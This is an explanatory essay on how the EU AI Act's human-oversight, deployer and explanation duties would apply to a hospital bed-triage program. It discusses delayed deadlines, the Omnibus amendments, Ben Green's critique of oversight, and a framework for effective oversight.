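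The article's requirement that a person be able to override the system seems to rule out supervised autonomy as van der Waa and colleagues designed it, because the supervisor could not stop a decision she disagreed with. Dynamic task allocation fits the article better, provided that the doctor can take a patient back from the agent before it has filled the bed. Once the bed is filled, reversing the decision would mean moving someone out of intensive care.

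Stopping the system is also harder on a ward than in a factory. An industrial robot is usually safe once it stands still, but patients keep getting worse after a triage program stops. A safe state would therefore have to include a doctor who is free to take over.

The Act requires a check by two people for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each missed 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9 per cent would get past both. In practice, a stranger who closely resembles the suspect may fool both, and each may look less carefully because someone else is checking too.

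EU or national law can drop this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This exception can remove the check where people need it most, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Competence, authority and time

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time isn't on the list, but "support" is better read as including enough time to do the job, since a nurse who has five seconds per recommendation can make little use of competence and authority. A hospital might still argue that staffing is its own business, because the same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

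### Explaining a decision to the overseer and to the patient

Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* page specifies that the explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

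In the bed example, the doctor and the woman who didn't get the bed need different explanations. Before she decides, the doctor needs one that is short enough to check and helps her judge whether the program is wrong. It might read, "Blood pressure weighed most (last reading 22:40). The training data included few patients over 65." The woman needs one afterwards that helps her judge whether the hospital treated her fairly. It might read, "A program estimated how much intensive care would help each patient and recommended someone else for the bed. The doctor reviewed your file and agreed, because she expected you to benefit less."

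A printout of the program's feature attribution would not be enough for the woman, because the main elements of the decision include the doctor's own reasons. Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs the system generates automatically, but these may not contain the doctor's reasons. A hospital that wants to give an honest answer months later should have its doctors write down their reasons at the time. The hospital also has to protect the other patient's privacy, which makes it hard to compare the two patients in detail. It is unclear whether the woman's husband can ask for the explanation if she dies, since the right belongs to the person subject to the decision.

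*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. A successful challenge might bring the woman compensation or change the hospital's policy, but it would come too late to get her the bed.

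Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, according to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society. One reason is that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right for automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the right. Article 86 may therefore matter most in decision support, where a person decides using AI advice.

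### Dates, guidance and standards

Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act and needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. The second is that it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, unless it poses no significant risk.

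The main date for the high-risk duties was originally 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

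| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for products under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the Act will take full effect in 2028 but that some systems have longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a triage program in November 2027 could keep selling the same model to private hospitals for years without complying with Article 14. It might also put off a redesign that would help overseers, because a significant change would end the exemption.

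Article 86 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Patients may still find it hard to use before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The exemption for older systems may also hinder them.

Hospitals already have a duty to support "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI systems. The Omnibus weakened this duty, and the text now states that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. But the Omnibus did not weaken Article 26, which will require overseers to have the competence their task needs.

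Organisations preparing for the new dates have little official guidance on oversight. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and it took comments until 23 June. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines are to cover the requirements for high-risk systems.

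If a provider follows the official technical standards, its system is presumed to comply. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), three standards were available as drafts for public comment in May 2026, and most of the others were still in preparation. The three drafts covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but not human oversight.

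### A triage program under the Act

Annex III lists triage systems for emergency patients. The bed program clearly belongs there if it ranks patients as they arrive in an emergency department, and less clearly if it ranks patients already on a ward. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, so the hospital can't avoid the rules by having a doctor make the final decision.

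If the program is high-risk under Annex III, the provider and the hospital would have to do the following.

| | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, write technical documentation, have the program's conformity assessed or assess it itself, affix the CE mark and register the program | Choose and train overseers, inform staff, carry out a data protection impact assessment where the law requires one and, if it is a public authority, check that the program is registered |
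| Oversight | Build in ways to overrule and stop the program, explain its limits and specify what the hospital must set up | Give overseers authority and support, and follow the instructions |
| Data | Train and test the program on suitable data | Make sure that the data it enters are relevant and representative |
| During use | Monitor how the program performs after sale | Monitor the program, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it and report if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately |
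| Patients | | Tell them that the program is involved, and explain decisions on request |

If the program is also a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, which must also cover the Act's requirements. The law sets a separate date for each reason a program is high-risk, so the provider would be safest planning for the earlier one. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products whose own laws already protect people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2027 to say where it will do so, and until then medical device makers can't be sure which oversight rules will apply. The Commission can't use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

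Doctors might also start using an ordinary chatbot to rank patients. Data Protection Report points out that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can become the provider. The hospital would then have to meet the duties in both columns, and few hospitals could write the technical documentation for a language model they didn't build.

The division of duties could close one of the gaps that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. In the earlier example, the developers knew that the program's training data included few older patients, but the doctor didn't. Under the Act, the provider has to make such limits clear, and the hospital has to choose someone competent to take them into account. If both do so, one person understands the program and knows that others will hold her responsible.

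The Act helps less when the program works as intended but applies a disputed priority. Suppose it gives parents extra points at the hospital's request. The doctor would find no malfunction. She could overrule the program in a particular case, and the priority might raise questions of discrimination, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to consider whether parents should get priority.

### Green's objection

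Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind rest on a false assumption, because "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). He says oversight policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the algorithms' flaws. For example, a hospital board might accept a faulty program because a doctor will check every recommendation, and the doctor may then take the blame for errors she couldn't spot.

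Green proposes a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight. An institution would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. Its proposal would then need democratic review and approval. For the bed program, the hospital could plant errors to test whether its doctors catch them, and an armed force could test its reviewers the same way. The hospital could then publish the results and let a publicly accountable body decide whether to approve the program.

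A defender of the Act can reply that it doesn't rely on oversight alone. Article 14 treats oversight mainly as protection against risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and risk management. This weakens the charge that oversight legitimises faulty systems, but only if the provider's assessment finds the faults. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment used a model whose bias nobody had removed, and showing them heatmaps barely helped.

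Kandikatla and Radeljić propose training overseers rigorously, reviewing them regularly, and giving them real authority to question the AI. They would also match the type of oversight to the risk, with a person in the loop for high- and medium-risk systems and on the loop for low-risk ones. But the level of risk only shows how badly a hospital needs oversight, not whether its staff can provide it. Training might give staff that ability, but Green could reasonably ask for evidence that it does.

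Green's proposal has drawbacks too. If the program would save lives even with poor oversight, patients may die while the hospital collects its evidence. Institutions can also neglect their duties, as the US Defense Department did when it let its civilian harm programme decline. Both problems are reasons to keep the tests short and repeat them, but neither justifies skipping them. A hospital can run most of the tests on old cases before the program affects anyone.

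### What effective oversight would take

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several fields and divides effective oversight into conditions that a hospital could check one by one.

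Three of the conditions concern monitoring. The overseer needs to have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. With the faulty blood-pressure cuff, the first condition fails if the doctor never gets the paper chart, the second if she has it but doesn't look at it, and the third if she sees the normal reading but assumes the chart is wrong. Better explanations on the screen might help with the third problem, but they can't supply a reading that the program doesn't have.

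The other two conditions concern intervention. The overseer must have the authority, skills and willingness to act, and a suitable action must be available. A junior doctor may recognise the error but not dare to overrule a program that her consultant trusts. Even if a senior doctor is willing to act, the man may already be in the bed.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. The least demanding is handover, when a person takes over from a failing system. The next is detecting errors and deciding whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The doctor and the program in the X-ray example didn't achieve synergy, because the program would have done better alone. Article 14 doesn't specify which level it requires.

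The framework also divides oversight among several roles. In its radiology example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects individual results, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's performance. A committee can restrict the tool to certain patients. Dividing oversight this way would help with the bed program that ranks night admissions lower, because someone who reviewed a month of recommendations could see the pattern.

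Adding overseers can create new problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The researchers also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These tests suggest that the template exposes gaps in a plan, but they don't show that organisations using it prevent more harm.

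Recent experiments have tested some of the abilities in Article 14, though they weren't designed around the Act. The 2025 firefighting study suggests that giving people a button to take over is not enough to make them intervene. The drone study by Faas and colleagues suggests that letting people reject a recommendation is not enough to make them feel responsible.

Neither experiment tested the kind of trained overseer that Article 26 describes. In a fairer test, trained staff would have the authority and time to overrule a system they use every day, and researchers would count the errors that still reach patients. The test would also need a comparison group without the extra time, to show whether that time, which the hospital would have to pay for, is necessary.
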